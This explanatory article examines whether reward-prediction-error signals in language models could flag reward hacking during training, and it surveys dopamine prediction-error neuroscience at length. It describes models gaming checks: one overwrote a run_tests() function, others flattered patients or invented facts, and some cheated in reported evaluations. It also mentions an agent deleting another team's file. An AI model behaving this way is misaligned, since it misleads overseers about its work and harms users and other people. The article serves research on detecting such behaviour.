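# Could prediction-error signals inside language models reveal reward hacking during training?

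## Reward, value and prediction error in language-model training

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner expected and the reward it then finds out it will get. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program uses trial and error to raise a numerical score. Neuroscientists borrowed it to explain why dopamine neurons fire as they do. Since 2024, several research groups have reported similar quantities inside large language models.

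After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring program or a second model grades them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the grader gives full marks to responses that don't accomplish the task, the model will increasingly produce such responses, which is called reward hacking.

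A model that starts to score well by a trick is, in one sense, doing better than expected. If its activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) reflect this difference between actual and expected reward, developers might be able to spot the trick while the model is still learning it. This would require that the signal exists, that reward hacking changes it in a way ordinary success does not, and that the change gives developers information they could not get from the model's outputs and the reward logs. Evidence for any one of these conditions only weakly supports the others.

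### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, sometimes called specification gaming, means getting a high score from the training reward without doing the intended task. For example, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medium and hard programming problems from the LeetCode website. A response earned 3.0 points if its code passed the unit tests and 0.5 if the code compiled. The model could earn the points without solving the problem by redefining a function named run_tests() so that it checked nothing.

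The model found this loophole during training, without being prompted to use it or shown how. Training favored the loophole because it earned more reward. Around the time hacking emerged, honest attempts solved roughly 35% of the problems and so earned about one point each on average from the tests, while overwriting the tests earned three points every time.

The 3.0 points are the proxy reward, the score that training uses. The intended reward is the score a perfect judge of the real task would give. Wong and colleagues could approximate it because they knew about the loophole and could check each response against the genuine tests. Developers who have not noticed a loophole have only the proxy. A model can also hack its reward without tampering. In the same group's medical chat environment, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess at the diagnosis, and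 in their biography environment it could raise its score by adding invented facts, because the score rewarded detail.

Current models still do this, some of them often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网), gives further rates from the ranking, with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

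Small gaps in that list mean little, but the gap between 4% and 50% is large enough to matter. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments with five repeats each, and that the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's category is slightly wider than the definition above. For example, it includes an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was still using.

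Other testers find the same behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six frontier models and told some agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of those agents, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. The instruction comes close to making the proxy, passing the visible tests, the stated goal, so the figure is probably high for ordinary use. All of these results come from finished models. The models either learned to cheat in training or kept cheating despite it, and a warning would be most useful during training.

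### Value and the temporal-difference error

A prediction error needs a prediction, and in reinforcement learning the prediction is called value. For a language model, the state s is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The return from step t is the total reward still to come, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

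G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value V(s) is the average return from state s over all the ways the model might continue. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that almost all language-model training of this kind sets the discount factor γ to 1, because the grader scores the response as a whole and there is no principled reason to give early tokens less credit.

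With γ at 1 and a pass-or-fail reward at the end, the value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will pass if it continues from there. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) define value this way in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They also estimate it directly by stopping at a paragraph break, having the model finish the answer several times, and counting how many of the finished answers are correct.

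Value depends on the policy, which is the model seen as a rule for choosing the next token. A half-written proof might have a value of 0.3 under a weak model that would finish it correctly three times in ten, and 0.9 under a stronger one, so the value of the same text changes as training changes the model. Value also depends on the reward. Just after a model has overwritten its tests, the value of the response so far is close to the maximum under the proxy reward but may be zero under the intended reward.

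The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how much one step changed the outlook. If the model moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r on the way, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

For example, a model might receive a reward of 1 if its final program passes a coding problem's tests and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 1. At the start, the model has an even chance of passing.

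| Step | What the model writes | V(s) | r | V(s′) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses a suitable algorithm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 2 | Mishandles empty inputs | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Finishes, and the tests pass anyway | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | +0.7 |

The last V(s′) is zero because no more reward can come after the response ends. The three errors add up to +0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. When γ is 1, the errors always add up to the final reward minus the starting value, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. TD errors therefore divide the total surprise of a response among the steps where the expected reward changed. If the tests had failed, the third error would have been −0.3 and the total −0.5.

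Even when the value estimates are perfect, individual errors can be large, but they average to zero. By definition, the true value of a state is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], so subtracting V(s) from both sides leaves an average δ of zero. In the third step, for example, if the estimate of 0.3 is right, then out of 100 continuations 30 pass, each with an error of +0.7, and 70 fail, each with an error of −0.3, so the errors total +21 and −21 and cancel.

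Now suppose the estimate stays at 0.3 while 60 of the 100 continuations pass. The average error becomes 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.3, the amount by which the estimate is too low. A persistent average error therefore means that the estimator is mispredicting something, but it does not identify the cause. The model may have improved since the estimates were last fitted, the tests may have become easier, or the responses may be passing by a trick. The errors also have to be averaged separately for each state, or at least over similar states, because overestimates on one kind of problem can cancel underestimates on another and bring the overall average to zero. If the estimator keeps learning, the average error will disappear even if its cause remains.

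### How PPO and GRPO use a baseline

The algorithms that fine-tune language models use these quantities in the advantage, which is how much better a response or step scored than the baseline. The textbook definition is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. When a model is only writing text, the token it picks fully determines the next state, which is the old text plus that token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the advantage then equals r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the TD error.

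The advantage sets the size and direction of the training update. In its basic form the change to the model's weights θ is

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that would make the action more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and a zero leaves them alone. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state does not change the update on average. It makes the updates much less noisy, which is why almost every method has one. The methods differ mostly in where the baseline comes from.

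Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns its baseline by training a critic, usually another copy of the language model, to predict the value at every token. Training moves the critic's predictions towards the returns of the sampled responses, which usually include a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. PPO also clips its updates to limit how much a single batch can change a token's probability.

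Lambert's book illustrates the critic with a response that receives a single reward of 0.73 at the end. The critic's predictions rise token by token, from 0.45 to 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73. The reward exceeds the first prediction by 0.28. The TD errors at each step are 0.10, 0.07, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02, which also add up to 0.28. PPO implementations commonly combine these two measures using generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the TD errors from the current token onwards and gives less weight to the distant ones.

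Critics are expensive. By the account in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically the same size as the policy it serves, and Lambert adds that researchers have not settled on a good recipe for training one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath project, does without. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, grades them all, and compares each with the others:

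Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one of four responses passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25, and the advantages are about +1.73 for the pass and −0.58 for each failure. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. A sound first step in a failed response therefore gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that made the response fail, so GRPO produces no step-by-step figures like those in the table above. If all the responses pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the rewards contribute no gradient.

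*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes GRPO's group mean as a dynamic baseline. The mean stands in for the value of the prompt, but it is calculated from the rewards after they are received, not predicted beforehand. The differences from the mean within a group always add up to zero, even if rewards have changed greatly since earlier in training. GRPO's advantages therefore can't be used for the check described in the previous section, which treats a persistent average error as a sign of misprediction. To find out whether rewards are higher than expected, a developer has to compare logs across training steps or get an expectation from another source. This limitation matters because GRPO is widely used, particularly for reasoning models. Wong and colleagues also used it, with 16 responses to each prompt.

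### Where a prediction error can exist

Talk of "the model's prediction error" can refer to very different objects.

One kind of prediction error is the advantage, which PPO and GRPO both compute during training. Advantages are stored in the training program's memory, outside any network's activations, so they exist regardless of what the language model represents. Developers can log them without extra computation.

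One prediction-error signal comes from an explicit critic, which PPO has and GRPO lacks. The critic outputs a value for each token, so subtracting neighbouring outputs gives temporal-difference (TD) errors. Researchers could also study the critic's activations, but developers normally set the critic aside when training ends.

The remaining place where a prediction error could occur is the policy's own activations, though this is contested. Here, an internal prediction-error signal means a pattern in those activations that behaves like a reward prediction error. The training code does not specify it. If it exists, the model learned it because it helped with predicting text or earning reward, and researchers have to search for it. Finding TD errors in a critic would not be evidence for it, since the trainer built the critic to produce values. The distinction is less clear when the critic is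 an extra output head on the policy network. Training the head then also shapes the shared activations, so finding value information there would be unsurprising.

### The policy does not see its reward

In standard fine-tuning, the reward affects the policy only by changing its weights. The policy writes a complete response, the grader scores it, and the training program turns the score into an advantage, which multiplies the gradient. In Lambert's sample code, one line multiplies the log-probabilities of the response by the advantages. The score is never an input to the network. The training program does run the network over the finished response again to compute the gradient, but it feeds in the same tokens, so with the same weights the activations are the same whether the reward is 0 or 1.

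The policy therefore cannot register every error in the table. The +0.7 at the third step arises when the tests pass, after the model has stopped writing. The trainer's program can compute that error, and a critic's predictions can enter into the calculation, but the policy has no later token at which to register it. The policy could register the changes from 0.5 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 0.3, because it can read the text that caused them. Before the end of a response, r is zero, so with γ at 1 the TD error is V(s′) − V(s), the change in expected success. To register even this change, the policy must carry some estimate of its own chances of success, which past rewards may have built into its weights.

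In some tasks, the policy's input includes outcomes. A coding agent may run the tests, receive three failures, and continue working. A search agent sends a query and receives results. *CriticSearch* (2025) keeps the returned search results in the model's context during training, where they can influence everything it writes next, but masks those tokens out of the gradient so that training does not teach the model to produce them. A prediction error in the full sense is possible in these tasks because the model can form an expectation, receive a result, and revise. The result is still only evidence about the reward, since the tests an agent can run may differ from the tests that decide its score. Experimenters can also write rewards directly into the prompt, as in a text-based gambling game, and much of the early evidence comes from such set-ups.

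### Tools for reading and changing activations

A transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, often several thousand numbers long, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Since a layer can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, the vector at a given token depends only on the text so far. The value of a state is also a function of the text so far, so the residual stream is the natural place to look for it.

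To find out whether the residual stream contains a quantity, researchers train a probe, a small model, to predict that quantity from the activations. Xu and colleagues built a value probe, a two-layer network that predicts reward from the vector at one layer, and trained it to minimise its TD errors. Probes can also target behaviour. Wong and colleagues trained one to output a score between 0 and 1 for reward hacking, and set the alarm threshold so that 5% of validation examples without reward hacking would trigger it. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but the model may not use it.

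A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from a model's activations, whereas a probe requires the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. The SAE is a second network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Its training objective penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of too many features at once. Researchers then inspect the features one by one, for instance by collecting the passages that activate each most strongly or by checking which ones rise and fall with a TD error. The feature labels are the researchers' interpretations, and two SAEs trained on the same model can divide its activations into different features.

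Steering and ablation change a model's activations but not its weights. In steering, the researcher picks a direction d in the residual stream, adds a multiple of it while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αd, and observes whether behaviour changes. If d represents "this is going well", steering along it should make the model act accordingly, perhaps by continuing with an approach when it would otherwise have backtracked. In ablation, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation vector that lies along d, or sets chosen coordinates to zero, and measures what the model can no longer do. Any large enough disturbance can damage a network, so ablation experiments need controls. When Xu and colleagues zeroed the 1% of coordinates that their value probe relied on most, they compared the result with zeroing the same number chosen at random and the same number chosen by a probe they had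 trained on next-token prediction.

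## How dopamine came to be read as a prediction error, and what is disputed

Researchers who look for prediction errors inside language models take most of their tests from about thirty years of work on dopamine neurons. These neurons are in the midbrain, mainly in two neighbouring regions, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. Their fibres reach the frontal cortex and the striatum, a large structure deeper in the brain that helps animals choose actions.

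By the early 1990s, researchers knew that dopamine was involved in reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effects. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways that carry it, often in preference to food, and they learn to press for food more slowly if a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. But recordings from single cells contradicted the simplest interpretation of this evidence, that dopamine signals reward itself.

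### The light, the juice and the missing juice

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from monkeys with the TD equation. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst followed the light instead of the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, with no new stimulus in between, so the dip must have come from the monkey's own expectation.

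The table shows what three possible signals would do in this task.

| Event | Reward signal | Value signal | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | Burst | No change | Burst |
| Light, after training | No change | Rise that lasts until the juice | Burst |
| Juice, after training | Burst | Return to baseline | No change |
| Juice fails to arrive | No change | Return to baseline | Dip below baseline |

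The recordings match the last column. The burst at the light was brief, and the cells later dropped below their resting rate, which is evidence against the idea that they signal value. A burst at the light would have been weak evidence by itself, because value also rises there.

To get the timing right, the model treats the light as a row of signals, one for each time step since it came on. The signal xᵢ(t) equals 1 exactly i steps after the light and 0 otherwise, and each has its own weight wᵢ. The predicted value is the weighted sum

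V̂(t) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ(t),

and after each trial every weight changes by

Δwᵢ = α Σₜ xᵢ(t)δ(t),

where α is a learning rate and δ is the TD error. The weights therefore store a separate prediction for each moment after the light, which is why the model dips at the right time when the juice is missing. Schultz and colleagues admitted that virtually nobody knew how a brain would represent a stimulus over time.

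The model also made predictions for new experiments. If light 1 always comes before light 2, and light 2 before juice, the burst should move all the way to light 1, and leaving out light 2 should produce a dip at the time it was due. The model only partly matched what happened when the timing of the juice changed. Juice that came half a second early or late produced a burst again, as predicted. Late juice also left a dip at the usual time. Early juice did not, though the simple model says it should, because the weights still predict juice at the usual moment. The monkey apparently stopped expecting the juice once it had arrived, and the model has no mechanism for that.

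*Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998) studied dopamine neurons while monkeys were still learning. The neurons' responses tracked changes in reward prediction within individual learning episodes.

### Blocking

Pairing alone might explain why the burst moved to the light. The monkey had seen the light before the juice many times, and perhaps any stimulus that precedes juice often enough comes to excite these cells, whether or not the juice is a surprise.

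Psychologists already had a test for this, called blocking. A rat first learns that a light means food, then gets food after the light and a sound together. In a later test, it behaves as if the sound meant nothing, even though the sound came before food every time. The light had already predicted the food, so there was no error left to learn from.

Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz ran this test on monkeys while recording from dopamine neurons (*Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, 2001). At first, juice followed picture A but not picture B. The monkeys then saw A together with a new picture X, and B together with a new picture Y, and got juice both times. X and Y preceded juice equally often, but the juice was a surprise only with Y. When each new picture later appeared alone, the monkeys licked in anticipation for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y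 and 0 after X. Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 responded to Y but not to X, 16 responded to both, 30 responded to neither, and none responded to X but not to Y.

This is strong evidence that pairing is not the whole explanation. The responses to the juice itself were less clear-cut. Early in the second stage, juice significantly excited only 19 of 38 neurons when it came as a surprise after B and Y, and it still excited 9 of 38 when A had already predicted it.

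Of the 16 cells that responded to X, 13 had also responded to picture B before B had ever preceded juice. Waelti and colleagues thought this was probably generalisation, meaning that B resembled A enough to set off a burst. Dopamine neurons still fired strongly when juice unexpectedly came after B, so the burst at B did not reflect an expectation of juice. A burst at a cue therefore does not by itself show that the animal has learned to expect a reward.

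### Does the size of the signal fit?

The size of a prediction error depends on how likely the reward was. If a reward of 1 comes with probability P, the error should be 1 − P when the reward arrives and −P when it doesn't. So a reward that comes a quarter of the time should produce an error of +0.75 when it arrives, and one that comes three-quarters of the time should produce an error of +0.25.

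Schultz's laboratory tested this by showing two monkeys pictures that signalled juice with probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Across 188 neurons, the burst of firing at the juice shrank as the probability rose, and the burst at the picture grew. The cells still responded to uncertain juice after thousands of pairings, so familiarity alone cannot explain why the response fades. The dips in firing on unrewarded trials also tended to deepen as the probability rose, but the trend was not statistically reliable in either monkey.

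Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, tried to recover the formula from the data instead of assuming it. Their monkeys had to look at a target at the right moment. Looking later within a rewarded window earned more water, and the window shifted without warning about every 100 trials, so the rewards kept changing. Bayer and Glimcher then used regression to find which weights on the current reward and the previous ten best predicted each cell's firing.

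A simple learner updates its estimate of the reward by

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ + α(Rₜ − Vₜ₋₁).

Its estimate before the current reward is therefore αRₜ₋₁ + α(1 − α)Rₜ₋₂ + …, a weighted average that favours recent rewards. With α at 0.5, the error Rₜ − Vₜ₋₁ gives the current reward a weight of +1 and the three before it weights of −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125, starting with the most recent. A cell that signalled only the size of the current reward would give past rewards no weight, while one that signalled average recent reward would give them positive weights.

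The recorded cells' firing increased strongly with the current reward and decreased with earlier rewards, whose influence faded out after six or seven trials. This is good evidence that the firing reflects a comparison between current and past reward. Reward history significantly affected 44 of the 50 cells, but on average it explained only 29% of the variation in a cell's firing.

The formula also failed for negative errors. When the current reward fell well below the recent average, the cells stopped firing, so a larger shortfall could not lower their rate any further. They fire about five times a second at rest, which leaves far more room for the rate to rise than to fall. Bayer and Glimcher suggested that a second system might carry negative errors. Later work found that the length of the pause in firing carries some of the information about how large a negative error is.

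They also found that the cells computed something close to a prediction error, but that it had no systematic relationship to how the monkeys changed their timing on the next trial. The monkeys were heavily trained and seem to have used some other strategy. A brain can apparently carry a prediction error even when the behaviour being measured barely depends on it.

Expectation might also have scaled the response down instead of subtracting from it. Suppose surprising drops of three sizes produce 4, 8 and 12 extra spikes a second. If the drops were expected, halving the response would give 2, 4 and 6, while subtracting 3 would give 1, 5 and 9. In 2015, Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard compared the responses of mouse dopamine neurons to surprising and expected drops of several sizes, and found that subtraction, which the TD equation also uses, fitted better.

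### Does the signal cause learning?

A cell's activity could track prediction errors perfectly without affecting what the animal learns. To test whether it does affect learning, researchers need to control the signal themselves. They can do this with optogenetics, in which they make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off through an optic fibre.

The review *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes two such experiments. In the first, from 2013, the experimenters put animals through a blocking procedure and stimulated their VTA dopamine neurons when the fully predicted reward arrived. This artificial burst of activity replaced the missing prediction error, and the animals learned about the second cue, which they would normally have ignored.

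The second experiment tested whether the dopamine burst at a familiar cue is a prediction that reward is coming or an error that occurs because expected reward has just risen. It used a blocking test, in which the prediction from cue A prevents the animal from learning about cue B. If the burst at A is that prediction, silencing it should let the animal learn about B, whereas if the burst is an error, the prediction should remain and learning should still be blocked. Blocking survived when the experimenters silenced the burst, so the cue response behaves like an error.

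### A test that does not depend on the model

In most of these experiments, the researcher has to make assumptions about how much a drop of juice is worth to the animal, or how quickly its expectations change, and can adjust them if the data fit badly. In 2008 the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean worked out conditions that any reward prediction error must satisfy, whatever the values and expectations are.

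*An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* sets out the conditions for a game in which people win or lose money:

- As long as the outcome is uncertain, winning and losing must produce different signals.
- An unlikely outcome must produce a larger signal than a likely one, so a win with a 25% chance should exceed a win with a 50% chance.
- If the player already knows the outcome for certain, a win and a loss must produce the same signal.

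On a graph of signal against probability, the lines for wins and losses therefore slope in opposite directions and meet where the outcome is certain.

Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, applied the conditions to human brain scans. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied them. But activity in the anterior insula, a region of cortex folded deep in the side of the brain, did not, so it cannot be a reward prediction error, whatever values or expectations one assumes. It may instead reflect how much an outcome stands out.

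The test is better at ruling out regions than at confirming them. These scans measure blood oxygen, which many kinds of neural activity affect, so a pass in the striatum isn't a measurement of dopamine. The conditions also mainly concern how the responses rank in size, so a signal can pass without doubling when the error doubles.

### Ramps: value or its rate of change?

In the classic experiments, the animal waits between a cue and a reward. When a rat instead walks towards a reward, dopamine release in the striatum often climbs steadily until the rat arrives. This looks much more like value than like a prediction error.

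In *Mesolimbic dopamine signals the value of work*, Hamid, Pettibone and colleagues (2015) defended the view that dopamine signals value. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, over several timescales and concluded that it tracks how much future reward the animal expects, and so how much effort is worth making.

The shape of the curve cannot settle this, because a rising value can produce a rising error. With γ at 1 and no reward yet, the TD error is the change in value. If value goes 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 as the animal approaches, the errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which also form a ramp. If value rises in equal steps, the error is constant. With γ below 1, value can rise without producing any error. A reward of 1 that is n steps away has the value γⁿ, and the error on the next step is γ × γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ = 0.

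So experimenters have to change value in a way that should produce different signals under the two accounts. In 2020 Uchida's laboratory did this with mice running down a virtual-reality corridor towards a reward. On some trials the experimenters suddenly moved the mouse forward. A value signal should step up to the level for the new position and stay there, whereas a signal for the rate of change should jump and fall back. They also changed the speed at which the corridor went by. At a higher speed, a value signal should be about the same at any given position, because value depends on where the mouse is, but an error signal should be larger, because value changes faster. The recordings fitted the rate of change in both cases. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats ramps as the approximate derivative of a hidden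 function, which makes them compatible with a TD error.

These experiments are the best evidence on ramps, but they leave some questions open. Once values are accurate, the average error is zero in every state, so a ramp of errors should disappear with enough training. One proposed explanation for a ramp that persists is that the animal is never quite sure where it is, so new sensory information keeps correcting its estimate and leaves an error at each step. In some recordings from rats, dopamine release also climbs while the firing of dopamine cells does not, which suggests that the striatum partly controls its own dopamine release. If so, firing could carry the error while release carries something closer to value.

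### The gradual backward shift

The 1997 model predicts that in the middle of training, the dopamine burst should move backwards from the reward towards the cue one step at a time, because the learner corrects each value using only the next one. Researchers took a long time to confirm this. The table shows the TD errors for a cue followed three steps later by a reward of 1, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting.

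| Trial | Cue appears | One step later | Two steps later | Reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In most early recordings, the burst at the juice seemed to shrink while the burst at the cue grew, with no burst moving through the time between them. The recordings therefore lacked one of TD learning's most distinctive patterns. They did not rule out the theory, because versions that update many earlier moments at once can move the burst to the cue almost directly.

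In the Schultz laboratory's experiment with probabilities, some dopamine cells fired faster and faster between the picture and the possible juice. The rise was greatest when the chance of juice was 50% and absent when the outcome was certain. The experimenters read it as a signal of uncertainty. Other researchers proposed that it came from averaging across trials. They argued that positive and negative errors move back in time from the juice towards the picture on different trials. These ought to cancel in the average, but the cells have little room to fire less, so the positive errors dominate. Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz rejected this explanation in *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty*.

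In 2022, Uchida's laboratory reported the gradual shift in mice learning for the first time that an odour predicted water. During training, the peak of dopamine activity in the ventral striatum moved earlier, from the water towards the odour. This supports TD learning more specifically than the original burst and dip do, because many theories predict that the response starts at the water and ends up at the odour, but few predict that it moves through the time in between.

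Critics still have a fair complaint about how TD models handle the delay between cue and reward. *Learning to Express Reward Prediction Error-like Dopaminergic Activity Requires Plastic Representations* points out that the models usually fill this delay with a chain of internal states, like the row of signals in the 1997 model. An animal can't know in advance which cue will matter, so every cue it meets would need its own chain before learning starts. The chain's length also limits how long after the cue a reward can come and still be linked to it. The brain must keep time somehow, but these models assume that it does without explaining how.

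### A circuit that subtracts

Most of this evidence shows that dopamine activity resembles a TD error but doesn't show where the subtraction happens. Campbell and colleagues in Uchida's laboratory looked for the subtraction in the connections between the striatum and the dopamine neurons.

The experimenters first replaced the natural reward with stimulation of dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens, at a strength matched to a drop of water. Mice smelled an odour, and the stimulation followed on 75% of trials. Over days, the dopamine response developed the classic features of a prediction error: a rise at the odour, a dip when the stimulation was omitted and a weaker response to expected stimulation. The odour response and the dip were each only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water.

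The training also changed a group of neurons in the striatum called D1 neurons, after the dopamine receptor they carry. As a value signal should, they became more active after the odour that predicted stimulation but did not respond to dopamine release itself.

Next, the experimenters used light to drive D1 neurons in untrained mice, with steady pulses and with upward and downward ramps. When steady stimulation started, dopamine neurons fired a burst and then settled below their baseline rate. They settled lower when the stimulation was stronger, and their firing dipped when it stopped. During a downward ramp, they fired a burst at the start and then stayed below baseline.

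That last result distinguishes a TD error from a plain rate of change. With constant value and no reward, the rate of change is zero, but the TD error is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is below 1. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second from the recordings, so a reward one second away would count for about half as much as an immediate one. At that γ, if value stays at 10, the error over one second is 5.3 − 10 = −4.7. An earlier estimate of γ from mice doing a different task was 0.56, though another was about 0.9.

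In a final experiment with real water, the experimenters silenced the lateral nucleus accumbens with a drug. Dopamine neurons then responded much more strongly to expected water, about the same to unexpected water, and less to the odour that predicted water. This is what should happen if the drug removes the expectation that the cells normally subtract.

This work is stronger evidence than another correlation would be, because the experimenters chose the input and could predict the output. The behavioural evidence is weaker. Mesa (2026) reports in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that another neuroscientist, Kauê Costa, said the case would be stronger if the stimulation changed the animals' choices. The mice made more facial movements after the odour that predicted stimulation, but some showed the neural changes without any detectable change in movement.

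### Predictions or causes?

The main rival theory, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), comes from Vijay Mohan K. Namboodiri at the University of California, San Francisco. A TD learner estimates what will follow a cue, whereas an ANCCR learner starts from a meaningful event, such as a reward, and looks backwards for its cause. The two directions can give very different probabilities. For example, if a tone comes before every drop of juice but only one tone in ten leads to juice, the forward probability is 10% and the backward probability is 100%. According to ANCCR, dopamine signals whether a meaningful event has a causal link to a recent one.

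In 2022, Namboodiri's group reported several results that they thought a prediction error could not explain. In one experiment, mice received drops of sugar water at random times, and their dopamine response to the drops grew with experience. If dopamine signaled a prediction error, the response should, if anything, have shrunk as the mice came to expect the drops a little more. But TD learning could still account for the growth if naive mice also had to learn what the drops were worth.

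A Harvard group answered the theory with an experiment on contingency, traditionally defined as the chance of reward when a cue is present minus the chance when it is absent. Mice learned that an odour predicted a reward. The group then added extra rewards at other times, without warning for some mice and after a second odour for others. Both kinds of extra reward lower the first odour's contingency, because they raise the chance of reward in its absence. But only the mice that got extra rewards without warning began to lick less after the first odour and show a smaller dopamine response to it.

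TD learning can explain the difference. The burst at a cue reflects the jump in value from the moment before. If the odour has a value of 0.8 and the waiting period between trials is worth nothing, the jump is 0.8. Rewards that come without warning make the waiting period valuable, and if its value rises to 0.3, the jump falls to 0.5. When a second odour announces the extra rewards, the value attaches to that odour instead. The waiting period's value then stays close to zero, so the jump at the first odour stays close to 0.8.

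This is a problem for ANCCR, which the Harvard group found did not fit the data. But the TD account works only if the model represents the waiting period in a suitable way. Researchers can choose that representation after seeing the data, which makes the theory harder to refute. Namboodiri told Mesa that the circuit findings of Campbell and colleagues do not completely rule out his model.

### Error or learning rate?

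In the simplest learning rule, the change in an estimate is the learning rate multiplied by the error, so a signal that makes an animal learn faster could be either the learning rate or the error. The difference matters because the sign of the error determines whether the estimate moves up or down, while the learning rate affects only how far it moves.

In 2023, a group at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia argued that dopamine sets the learning rate, or how fast behaviour changes. They recorded the face and body movements of untrained mice as they learned to expect water after a cue. Mice differed in how strongly their dopamine neurons responded to the first rewards. Those differences predicted how the animals' learned behaviour developed, but not how their dopamine response to the cue developed. The group also stimulated dopamine neurons at natural strengths and saw several effects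 that value learning does not predict. A model in which dopamine sets the learning rate fitted the results better.

The blocking experiment with stimulation counts against the simplest version of this idea. When a reward is fully expected, the error is zero, and multiplying it by a higher learning rate still gives zero, so stimulation should have taught the animals nothing. This objection doesn't apply to the Janelia model, which uses a different error, about the animal's performance, that dopamine only scales. The mice of Campbell and colleagues gradually developed a response to the cue and a dip when the reward was omitted, which are harder to fit, although both effects were very small. Dopamine may also both signal the error and set the learning rate, perhaps in different parts of the striatum.

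### Errors about more than the amount of reward

In standard TD learning, an event matters only if it changes the expected amount of reward. Dopamine neurons seem to respond to other surprising events too. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, by Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), concerns events that are surprising but no better or worse than expected, such as one flavour of milk arriving in place of another that the rat likes equally well. The pattern of firing across a small group of neurons identified what had been mispredicted, which was not evident from individual cells or overall averages.

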